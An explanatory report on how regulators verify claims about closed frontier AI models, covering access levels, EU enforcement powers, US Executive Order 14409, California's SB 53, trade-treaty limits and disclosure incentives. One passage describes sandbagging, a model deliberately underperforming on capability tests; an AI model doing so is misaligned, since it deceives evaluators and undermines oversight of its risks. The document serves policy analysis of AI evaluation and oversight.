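# Access rules for AI systems that depend on verification when developers keep the internals secret

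## What is being verified, by whom, and what is withheld

Governments, large buyers and business partners sometimes require someone to check a claim about an AI system before they admit it to a national market, a government network or a joint project. The claim may be about what the system can do or whether it is safe enough for their purpose. A rule that makes entry depend on such a check is a verification condition. These checks are difficult because most of the strongest AI models are trade secrets. Their developers sell the use of them over the internet but keep the underlying files and many of their test findings private. The developer, who gains most from a favourable answer, therefore tends to hold the evidence that would settle the claim.

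These arrangements involve three roles. The gatekeeper grants or refuses access. The developer built the system and holds its internals, the parts and records that outsiders cannot see. The verifier checks claims about the system, and may be the gatekeeper's own staff, a public testing body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or a private auditor.

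In a hypothetical case, a national regulator will admit a new AI model to its market only if someone shows that the model cannot give substantial help with a serious cyberattack. The developer says the model cannot do this and that its own tests confirm it. The developer will let outsiders try the model but will not show them its files, training data or test results.

"Substantial help" needs a definition before anyone can check for it. The regulator can use the one in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a risk by naming an attacker, a method and a target. Its main example is a technical non-expert who looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure and tries to exploit them. The model gives too much help if it lets that person work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.

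Checking a claim in this sense falls well short of mathematical proof. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely, and warns that some important claims cannot be verified at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or describes a system or the company behind it, and keeps "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. For example, scoring the model on a hundred hacking tasks is evaluation, while the harder job of deciding whether those scores support the claim that it "cannot give substantial help" is verification.

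### Two meanings of "access"

People in this field use "access" to mean both a system's access to a market or partner and a verifier's access to the system. In the invented case, the regulator decides whether the model reaches the market, while the developer decides how much of the model the verifier sees, unless a law overrides the developer's decision.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers both the regulator's access to a model and the model's access to the market. It sets out how the European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 2, the Commission can demand access to a model through an API (an interface that lets outside software send it requests), and to its source code, its weights and the machines that host it, at any level of access the provider's own employees have. Under Article 5, the Commission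 can, in urgent cases, keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. Much of the bargaining in these disputes is over whether a developer will open up more of the model in the hope of getting it admitted, or give up the market to keep the model closed.

### What the developer keeps inside

The weights are the most valuable of the internals. They are the numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and determine the model's output. Anyone with a copy more or less has the product. A verifier with the weights could run the model on its own machines, train it further on hacking examples to see how good at hacking it gets, and look at what happens inside it during a task. The verifier would also need the architecture, which is the structure of the calculation that uses the weights, to make sense of any internal measurement.

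Source code includes the software around the model, in particular the "scaffolding" that lets it use tools and keep working through a long task. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that scaffolding can change performance significantly even when the model stays the same. A verifier who tests the bare model may therefore underestimate what the product can do.

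Training data gives some indication of what a model may have learned. Training on a large collection of working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) makes the claim of inability look weaker, while filtering such material out makes it look somewhat stronger. Charnock and colleagues list figures that would help, such as the share of "dual-use" material, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, and an estimate of how much of it the filters missed.

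Safeguards include training that makes the model refuse certain requests, and filters that screen prompts and answers. They make it harder for a verifier to measure what the model can do. When a model declines to write an exploit, the verifier cannot tell from the refusal whether it could have written one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have versions with minimal safeguards, which developers often call "helpful-only", as well as the version on sale.

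Unpublished test results might settle the matter fastest. Full transcripts can show whether the model did badly because it lacked the skill or because the testers didn't give it a fair chance. Charnock and colleagues also warn about developers who report only the scores with safeguards switched on, which makes a system look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Developers can also share less than the full results. OpenAI once gave METR, an independent evaluation group, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. Such a statement reveals almost nothing, but the evaluator has to take the developer's word for it.

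Even when a developer shares a lot of information, the verifier still has to confirm that nothing important is missing. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. One check they suggest is comparing a company's records of computing use with the models it has declared, since a large unexplained training run may point to a model that no auditor has seen.

### How far a verifier can see

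With black-box access, the verifier sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced. White-box access lets the verifier examine the weights and follow the internal computation. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often had only black-box access and only days to do their work. The evaluators AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

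The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock's group proposed three access levels to define it. Each level specifies how much of the model is visible, what information the developer supplies, and how much time the developer allows.

| Level | What the verifier can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
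| AL1, black-box | Query it and read its written reasoning; try snapshots from earlier in training and a helpful-only version; switch safety filters on and off | System prompt (standing instructions), broad topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, list of safeguards and filter performance | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | All of AL1, plus train it further on the verifier's own data, see output probabilities, change how it picks words, see the filters' responses | All of AL1, plus tool configurations, run-time settings and detailed internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
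| AL3, white-box | All of AL2, plus view and change its internal activity, train it towards objectives of the verifier's choosing, inspect the filters directly | All of AL2, plus a detailed breakdown of datasets, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

AL1 gives the verifier black-box access to a helpful-only version of the model, which is much more useful for checking the cyber claim than the safeguarded product any paying customer can query. At AL2, the verifier could train the model on worked hacking examples and see whether its scores rise sharply. At AL3, the verifier could search the model's internal activity for traces of a skill that never appears in its answers.

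Charnock and colleagues thought developers could clearly provide AL2. But they wrote that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on closed models, and that the evidence for its value came from models whose weights anyone can download. In principle, a developer could allow white-box evaluation without handing over the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the system but cannot copy its weights.

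Sources define "black-box" and "grey-box" access differently. Charnock's group counts a model's written reasoning as black-box material, while Brundage and colleagues put it under grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has usage logs and system prompts but no access to the model's internals. A gatekeeper can therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it "gave grey-box access" unless the developer also lists what it handed over.

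### Showing that an ability is there, and showing that it is not

The invented rule concerns a capability claim, which is a statement about what a system can or cannot do. A safety claim is a statement that a system, with its safeguards, will not cause a given harm. Goemans and colleagues distinguish three kinds of argument, based on inability (the model cannot do it, even with no safeguards), control (it cannot do it given the safeguards) and trustworthiness (it could, but reliably will not). The regulator is asking only about inability; control and trustworthiness support safety claims. To check inability, the verifier wants the safeguards off, while to check control it wants them on so that it can attack them.

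Inability is the simplest of these arguments, and developers mostly relied on it in 2024, but it is becoming unavailable for the strongest models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected developers of much more dangerous systems to argue from safeguards or from the system's reliable behaviour. At the start of September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such a model would presumably fail the invented rule however good its safeguards were. Its developer would have to ask for a different rule that accepts a safety claim, and the details of the safeguards would then be the most important evidence.

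If the developer instead claimed that its model *can* break into well-defended systems, one good demonstration would be enough to verify the claim. The verifier would set up a target that is new to the model and see whether the model gets in.

Testing cannot conclusively prove that a model is unable to do something. A model that fails may lack the skill, or the verifier may have written poor prompts or left out tools or extra training that would have let it succeed. Goemans and colleagues call the verifier's shortfall underelicitation, and for the most demanding cases they want evaluators to keep going until no known technique seems likely to bring a large improvement. A model might also underperform strategically, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical in 2024. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected it to become more likely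 as models improve, and gave it as one reason why outsiders will increasingly need non-public information.

If the verifier makes 300 independent attempts at one kind of attack and all of them fail, it can be fairly confident that the true success rate per attempt is below 1%. At a true rate of *p*, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. But if the true rate were 0.5%, all 300 would still fail about 22% of the time, and an attacker who made 500 attempts would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. More failed attempts would let the verifier rule out lower rates, but never show that the rate is zero, and the calculation covers only the attacks and methods that the verifier tried.

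Goemans and colleagues also use stand-in tasks, capture-the-flag exercises in which the model has to find a hidden string of text in a target system. They concede that evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly at, and that a hostile state may have a private collection of software flaws it could use to train the model. Their partial remedy for the second problem is a cautious threshold, so that the model can improve somewhat in an attacker's hands without immediately becoming dangerous.

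Secrecy therefore hinders verification much more when a developer claims that its system can't do something. A developer can demonstrate an ability in public without revealing the system's internals. To make a claim of inability believable, it needs the version without safeguards, the further training and the full test records, all of which it withholds.

### Neither confirm nor deny

Some organisations "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND), which means they give the same non-answer whatever the truth is. According to *When to Refuse to Confirm or Deny Holding Information*, guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office on freedom-of-information requests, the aim is to prevent anyone from inferring whether a public body holds the information. The body must therefore be able to give this reply even when it holds nothing, since otherwise the reply would reveal that it holds something. The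 US Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023) requires staff to give a set NCND sentence about the location of nuclear weapons even where the location seems obvious, although a commander at an accident must confirm their presence if the public may be in danger. New Zealand's ban on nuclear-armed ships conflicted with this policy. An AI developer that followed NCND strictly would have to give the same answer about the hacking ability of every model it makes, including those too weak to help anybody hack.

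A flat refusal reveals more than an NCND reply. "We have the results and will not release them" confirms that there are results. The ICO cites the case of a man who asked a British government department about surveillance of him. The department admitted that it held some information but declined to provide it. A tribunal ruled that it should have neither confirmed nor denied holding any, because the admission itself disclosed something about him. In selective disclosure, the developer publishes the tests that went well and does not mention the rest. Since the large AI developers publish long reports on their new models, a gatekeeper has more reason to worry about selective disclosure than about strict NCND. Sometimes the developer does not know the answer because it never ran the test or ran it carelessly. The remedy is then to run the test properly, but a gatekeeper who has received only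 an NCND reply cannot tell whether there is a result to ask for.

In the invented case, the regulator must assess a claim that outside testing cannot fully settle, and the developer will not give access to the model's internals. The case raises the question of what a gatekeeper can do when the developer withholds the best evidence.

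## How access rules are written: trigger, evidence, default and penalty

After defining "substantial help" with a cyberattack, a regulator still has to decide which models need checking (the trigger), what their developers must show (the evidence), whether people may use a model in the meantime (the default), and what a developer loses by refusing (the penalty). Leaving one of these out of the rule still has an effect. For instance, if a law states no default, the model stays on sale.

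Lawmakers have mostly chosen the amount of computation used to train a model as the trigger, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the threshold as 10²⁶ FLOPs in California and 10²⁵ in the EU. A developer knows this number before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough guide to danger because a well-designed small model can outperform a poorly designed larger one. The trigger can instead be an ability, such as hacking skill above a certain level, which is closer to what the regulator cares about. But somebody then has to test the model to find out whether the rule covers it, and a developer who refuses the test may never come under the rule.

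The evidence a rule requires can range from a signed statement to the model's weights. Requiring more evidence helps the verifier reach a more reliable conclusion, but it also gives the developer a stronger reason to refuse.

### Who gains from delay

Suppose the model in the hacking case would earn its developer €2 million a day in the regulator's country. A dispute over the internals would last 180 days, and the developer values their secrecy at €250 million. If it discloses them, it can start selling at once.

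With a closed default, nobody may sell the model until a verifier has checked the claim. Refusing access then costs the developer €360 million in lost sales, so it does better to grant access. With an open default, sales continue during the dispute and the developer risks only a fine. With a €600 million fine and a 30% chance of paying it, the expected cost is €180 million, and the developer does better to keep the internals secret.

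The fine in this example is much larger than the lost sales but deters less, because the regulator has to win a case before it can collect. Under a closed default, the developer loses money for every day of delay, and no one has to prove anything against it. The developer benefits from delay under an open default, particularly if it expects to replace the model before the case ends.

A closed default only works if the developer wants access to the market badly enough. At €1 million a day, the same developer would lose €180 million in sales over 180 days and would stay out of the market. A closed default also hurts the gatekeeper's public, because hospitals and security teams that would have used the model have to do without it. And a regulator whose staff lose nothing by waiting may take longer than it needs to.

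A rule can also grant access after a fixed period, whether or not the verifier has finished. The developer then knows the longest that a review can delay access, but it may be tempted to answer the verifier's questions slowly so that the period ends first.

### The European Union's powers, step by step

The EU's AI Act has an open default for general-purpose models. A provider (the Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the market) needs no approval before selling. The European Commission has to step in afterwards, mostly through its AI Office, and the Act gives it a series of increasingly intrusive powers, which it could start using in August 2026.

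Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the technical documentation the Act already requires providers to keep, and for any further information it needs to judge whether a provider is complying. The request must include its purpose, a deadline and a warning about the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

How many such requests a company receives depends partly on whether it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate new models, unless a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. Companies that decline to sign, as Meta did, must demonstrate compliance another way. According to Commission guidelines cited by Kodama and Chen, these companies should expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

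Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents do not show whether the provider complies. The office can also do so when it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The European Commission set out how such an evaluation works in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755.

The Commission first adopts a decision that specifies the tools, components and conditions of access, with a time limit. The decision can set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow to run the tests. Besides the code, weights and employee-level access, Article 2(2) lets the Commission ask to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs. The full list is roughly equal to Charnock and colleagues' white-box level, AL3. But the access has to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, so officials could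 not routinely demand the weights. In the hacking case, they would presumably have to explain why a version without safeguards was not enough.

Under Article 2(3), the Commission can make a provider switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access to the model, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Providers normally log how people use their models. If a provider logged the Commission's tests, it would learn which abilities worried the officials and which prompts they used, and it could adjust its filters or retrain the model on those prompts.

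The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the work. Article 3 requires it to consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources between an expert and a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must keep what they see confidential and have proper information security. The provider can object in writing to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss one whose independence comes into serious doubt. Article 4 allows the Commission to keep a standing list of experts or to appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Contracts with a provider do not automatically exclude an expert, but weighing them could be awkward because the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models often gained it by agreement with the developers.

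Article 93 gives the Commission power over market access. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Article 101 sets the penalty, a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, as in the example above. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model under Article 92 or for giving incomplete or misleading information under Article 91, so it can punish a refusal without first showing that the model is dangerous.

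The European Commission cannot fine a provider quickly, because it must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file under strict terms. The Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise the fine. These protections are reasonable, but the model stays on sale during this process.

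Interim measures are the exception because they turn the open default into a closed one. Under Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it has opened formal proceedings. To do so, it needs a preliminary finding of an infringement and urgency arising from a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A refusal to give access might well count as the infringement, but on a plain reading it would not establish urgency. The Commission would therefore have to argue that the model is dangerous from the evidence it already had, while the provider held the rest.

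Admission under these rules is never final, because the Commission can reopen a closed case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly. The rules give European regulators seeking access to frontier models leverage in negotiations as well as a procedure to follow.

### Executive Order 14409

The United States took almost the opposite approach. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 required several agencies to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework within 60 days. The benchmark would test how well AI models can hack, and a model above a set threshold would become a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, makes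 that determination. Under the framework, developers could have a model assessed and, if it is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Developers and officials would choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The same section expressly bars mandatory licensing by providing that nothing in it authorises the government to require a licence, clearance or permit to develop or release a model. The order therefore creates no formal verification condition. A developer who declines to take part can still release its model, and the order contains no penalty.

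The 30-day limit is a clock of the kind described above. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, which called the cut a compromise between the administration's national-security and anti-regulation camps. Thirty days contain 20 to 22 working days, which is about the minimum that Charnock and colleagues wanted for black-box and grey-box testing, and probably too little for white-box testing.

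The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed three ways a voluntary scheme could leave gaps: major developers may stay out, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. It also predicted that developers who take part would face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of attack tests. This gives a developer with something to hide a reason to stay out, and the order offers little incentive to join.

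The scheme may not be voluntary in practice. According to the Mondaq analysis, participation might become almost compulsory, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract national-security scrutiny. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". The administration had shown that it could act against a model by other means when it used an export-control order in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to one. A developer deciding whether to volunteer would be unwise to consider only the wording of section 3.

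### A framework that the public cannot read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August 2026 that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The White House did not publish the text.

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people familiar with that meeting. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but does not clearly define either term. Officials want to receive models close to their commercial form and will hold them in high-security environments with detailed access logs. The developer's staff may have only limited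 use of a model during the review. Models with open weights appear to be outside the framework, which is odd given Washington's worries about Chinese ones. Some developers of open-weight models feared that customers would prefer closed systems that seemed to have the government's approval.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview. A company that has not read the framework cannot design its tests around it or judge whether taking part is worthwhile.

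Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued for it on 1 September. The first documents arrived within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, described 132 pages that were almost entirely blacked out. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) claims that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The order's wording does not support a claim that strong, but the order is only part of the arrangement.

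On 30 October the government refused to release any of the main records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) examines the government's letter and its index of the withheld material, which came to 60 pages. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July and called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft executive order that, according to the government, covers the legal authority for the scheme. The other 28 are messages, nearly all of them emails to AI developers, that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access. The government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of its internal deliberations. For the partner lists it also cited commercial secrecy, because it had drawn them from the developers' confidential customer lists. The Information's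 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal, and added that the two sides had reached an agreement about the documents in September. As of early November 2026, the framework was still secret and no court appeared to have ruled on the government's reasons.

There is a decent argument for keeping the benchmark's test questions secret, and perhaps its exact threshold. A developer who knew the test tasks could train a model to fail them and so stay below the threshold, and a published list of what the NSA considers dangerous would help attackers. These reasons are much weaker for the rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts and what makes a company a trusted partner.

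The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected instead that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluations independently. These centres already have secure facilities and expert staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners.

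This would keep the test questions secret while letting someone else check the marking. But the centres it names work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the developers than of the NSA, whose marking they would check. The European Commission also investigates and decides its own cases, but its rules are public, the provider can answer the findings, and a court can review the fine. A developer who disagreed with the NSA director would have none of these protections under the order, which expressly creates no enforceable rights.

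On 29 September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories promised internal controls, internal teams to check that those controls work, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement, and no company's access to a market depends on what the auditors find. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met representatives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 3 December, and that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month.

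### The Senate bill and California's law

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and details of the architecture and training. The default would be closed, meaning nobody could deploy such a system without complying. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

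As drafted, the bill makes deployment depend on disclosure rather than test results. A developer that disclosed everything could release its model even if the tests went badly, while one with a strict secrecy policy could not release even a harmless model. The bill therefore targets secrecy unusually directly and leaves the question of what counts as safe enough for later. Because the penalty is charged daily, a developer pays more the longer it delays, which would not be true of a single fine.

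The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. As of July 2026, Congress had still not imposed any such requirement, and the Congressional Research Service described mandatory testing before release as an option for lawmakers to consider. A newer proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argued that a civilian agency could be "seen and questioned" in a way that the security services could not.

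California's SB 53 requires much less, but it is in force. It applies to developers who have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOPs. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have stricter duties, and must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outsiders and protect their weights. As Kodama and Chen explain, a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework or failing to report a serious incident. The usual deadline for a report is 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, allows 72 hours.

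California requires developers to make public commitments and punishes them if they lie or break those commitments, but it doesn't require anyone to verify anything before a model goes on sale. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. In the hacking case, the developer would publish its method for testing cyber abilities and a summary of its conclusions, but could keep the transcripts inside the company.

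The law opens one unusual route to the internals by protecting employees who report to the authorities that their company has broken the law or is creating a catastrophic danger. An official might then hear about a bad test result from the person who ran the test. This protection may matter more than the fines, since a $1 million fine is about 26 minutes of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

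### Trade treaties and source code

Trade agreements may prevent a government from demanding source code. Article 14.17 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, bars a member from requiring access to source code as a condition of importing, selling or using software from another member. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) has a similar ban that also covers algorithms expressed in the code. Negotiators meant to stop governments from extracting trade secrets in return for market access, but the wording also covers access rules that require source code as evidence for verification.

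The two bans have different exceptions. The CPTPP ban covers only mass-market software, excluding critical infrastructure software. It allows source-code terms in commercially negotiated contracts, so a private buyer can insist on seeing the code. The USMCA ban isn't limited to mass-market products, but it lets a regulator or court obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against disclosure. Neither agreement's digital-trade chapter applies to government procurement, so a ministry buying an AI system for its own network can demand more than a regulator deciding whether the public may buy it. Both agreements also have general exceptions for essential security.

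If the regulator in the hacking case were Canadian and the developer American, the USMCA would apply. A standing rule that every developer must submit source code before selling would probably break the ban. A demand for one developer's code would fit the exception if officials had a particular reason to doubt that developer's claim. The EU belongs to neither agreement, but its method of investigating one provider at a time would also fit the exception. The Senate bill is harder to classify because it would make every large developer, including any from Canada or Mexico, hand over code on request. Lawyers could argue about whether a testing programme for all of them counts as a series of specific examinations.

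The two clauses also leave a gap for AI, because they protect source code and nobody writes a model's weights as code. A government could argue that it may demand the weights even where it may not demand the much less valuable program that runs them. A developer would reply that this defeats the purpose of the clause. No treaty panel has settled the point, and a developer would generally need its own government to bring the case. A regulator can avoid the problem if black-box tests are good enough for its purpose, because they require no source code.

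The trade clauses limit the evidence a government may demand. The rules that do the demanding compare as follows.

| Rule | Trigger | Evidence | Default while the claim is unverified | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Regulation 2026/1755 | General-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties from 10²⁵ FLOPs; evaluation if documents are insufficient or the AI Office suspects a systemic risk | Documents first, then access up to weights and employee level | Open, unless the Commission restricts the model or orders interim measures | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible loss of the market |
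| US Executive Order 14409 | Developer volunteers; model exceeds a classified threshold for hacking ability | Access to the model for up to 30 days; further terms unpublished | Open | None in the order; informal pressure possible |
| White House Accord | Company signs | Internal controls and outside audits | Open | None formal |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (not passed) | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Code, data, weights and training details on request | Closed until the developer complies | No deployment; at least $1 million a day for violations |
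| California's SB 53 | At least 10²⁶ FLOPs; stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, incident reports and risk summaries | Open | Up to $1 million per violation |

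## Why developers stay silent and what their silence reveals

Developers sometimes refuse to show the internals behind a claim because the evidence is bad, but they can also have reasons to keep the internals of a safe model secret. The more of those reasons apply, the less a regulator can infer from a refusal.

### Reasons for withholding

Developers often say that disclosure would help their competitors. A rival that learns which methods worked can skip many expensive failed experiments. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method, and cited competition and safety as the reasons. OpenAI had published the size of the previous model, GPT-3.

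A developer may also fear that someone will steal or leak the weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them online. A developer cannot undo a leak like that, and from its point of view, giving a regulator a copy of the weights creates another way for them to leak.

Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. It works better if the answers include the model's written reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning and hid the full text, partly for competitive advantage. Charnock and colleagues include written reasoning in even their lowest level of access for verifiers, so hiding it to prevent copying can also hinder safety checks.

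Disclosing training data can give evidence to people who want to sue. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that training data is among the subjects on which developers disclose least. It also reports, in a footnote, that Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. The index does not link the settlement to any developer's silence, but a settlement of that size gives lawyers a good reason to advise against disclosure.

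Sometimes a developer's own government makes the decision, as it did with the export-control order against Anthropic. The classified hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409 could cause a similar but less visible problem, since a company presumably cannot share its score with a regulator in Brussels.

Developers may also stay silent because their results are bad. Such cases seldom come to light, but one involved Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before it released Llama 4, and that companies could choose which scores to publish. The votes measured how much people liked the answers and had little to do with safety, but a developer could select its best safety results in the same way.

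Of these reasons, only bad results provide much evidence about whether the model is safe, because the others could apply just as well to a harmless model.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 kinds of information they might publish, such as how much computing power they used in training and whether outsiders could repeat their risk tests. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69 out of 100. The average was 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

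IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney published nothing about their training data, their models' risks or any steps they take to reduce those risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

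Part of the fall in the mean score comes from changes in the Index itself. The 2025 edition replaced the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. It also added four companies, which averaged 21.5. Without those four, the mean would have been about 49. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies its researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Among companies scored in both years, Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14.

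Companies tend to publish the results of capability and risk tests, but often without enough detail for a verifier to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model that has seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

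A newer survey, *MÖVE* (2026), covered only documentation. This benchmark for the German public sector scored 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the EU AI Act's documentation criteria. The average was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. Because the questions and models are different, this score is not evidence that transparency has improved since 2025. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, came first with 38. Anyone can download the weights of the ten highest-scoring models.

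Both surveys measure what companies tell the public. A developer with a poor score may still show a regulator a great deal in private, and one with a good score may withhold the single result the regulator needs.

### Why the safest should speak first

An old argument in economics holds that none of this secrecy should last. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller may label a box "at least six apples" or leave it blank, but may not lie. A careful buyer who reads "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with a blank label is empty.

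The same reasoning applies to the hacking case. Suppose a reliable test scores models for safety from 0 to 100, and five developers know their models would score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The regulator knows these five scores but not which developer has which. If a developer stays silent, the regulator rates its model at the average score of all the models whose developers are silent. A higher rating gets a model admitted on easier terms.

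| Scores of the developers still silent | Rating the regulator gives each of them | Next to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | The developer with 90 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70 | 40 | The developer with 70 |
| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | The developer with 50 |
| 10, 30 | 20 | The developer with 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

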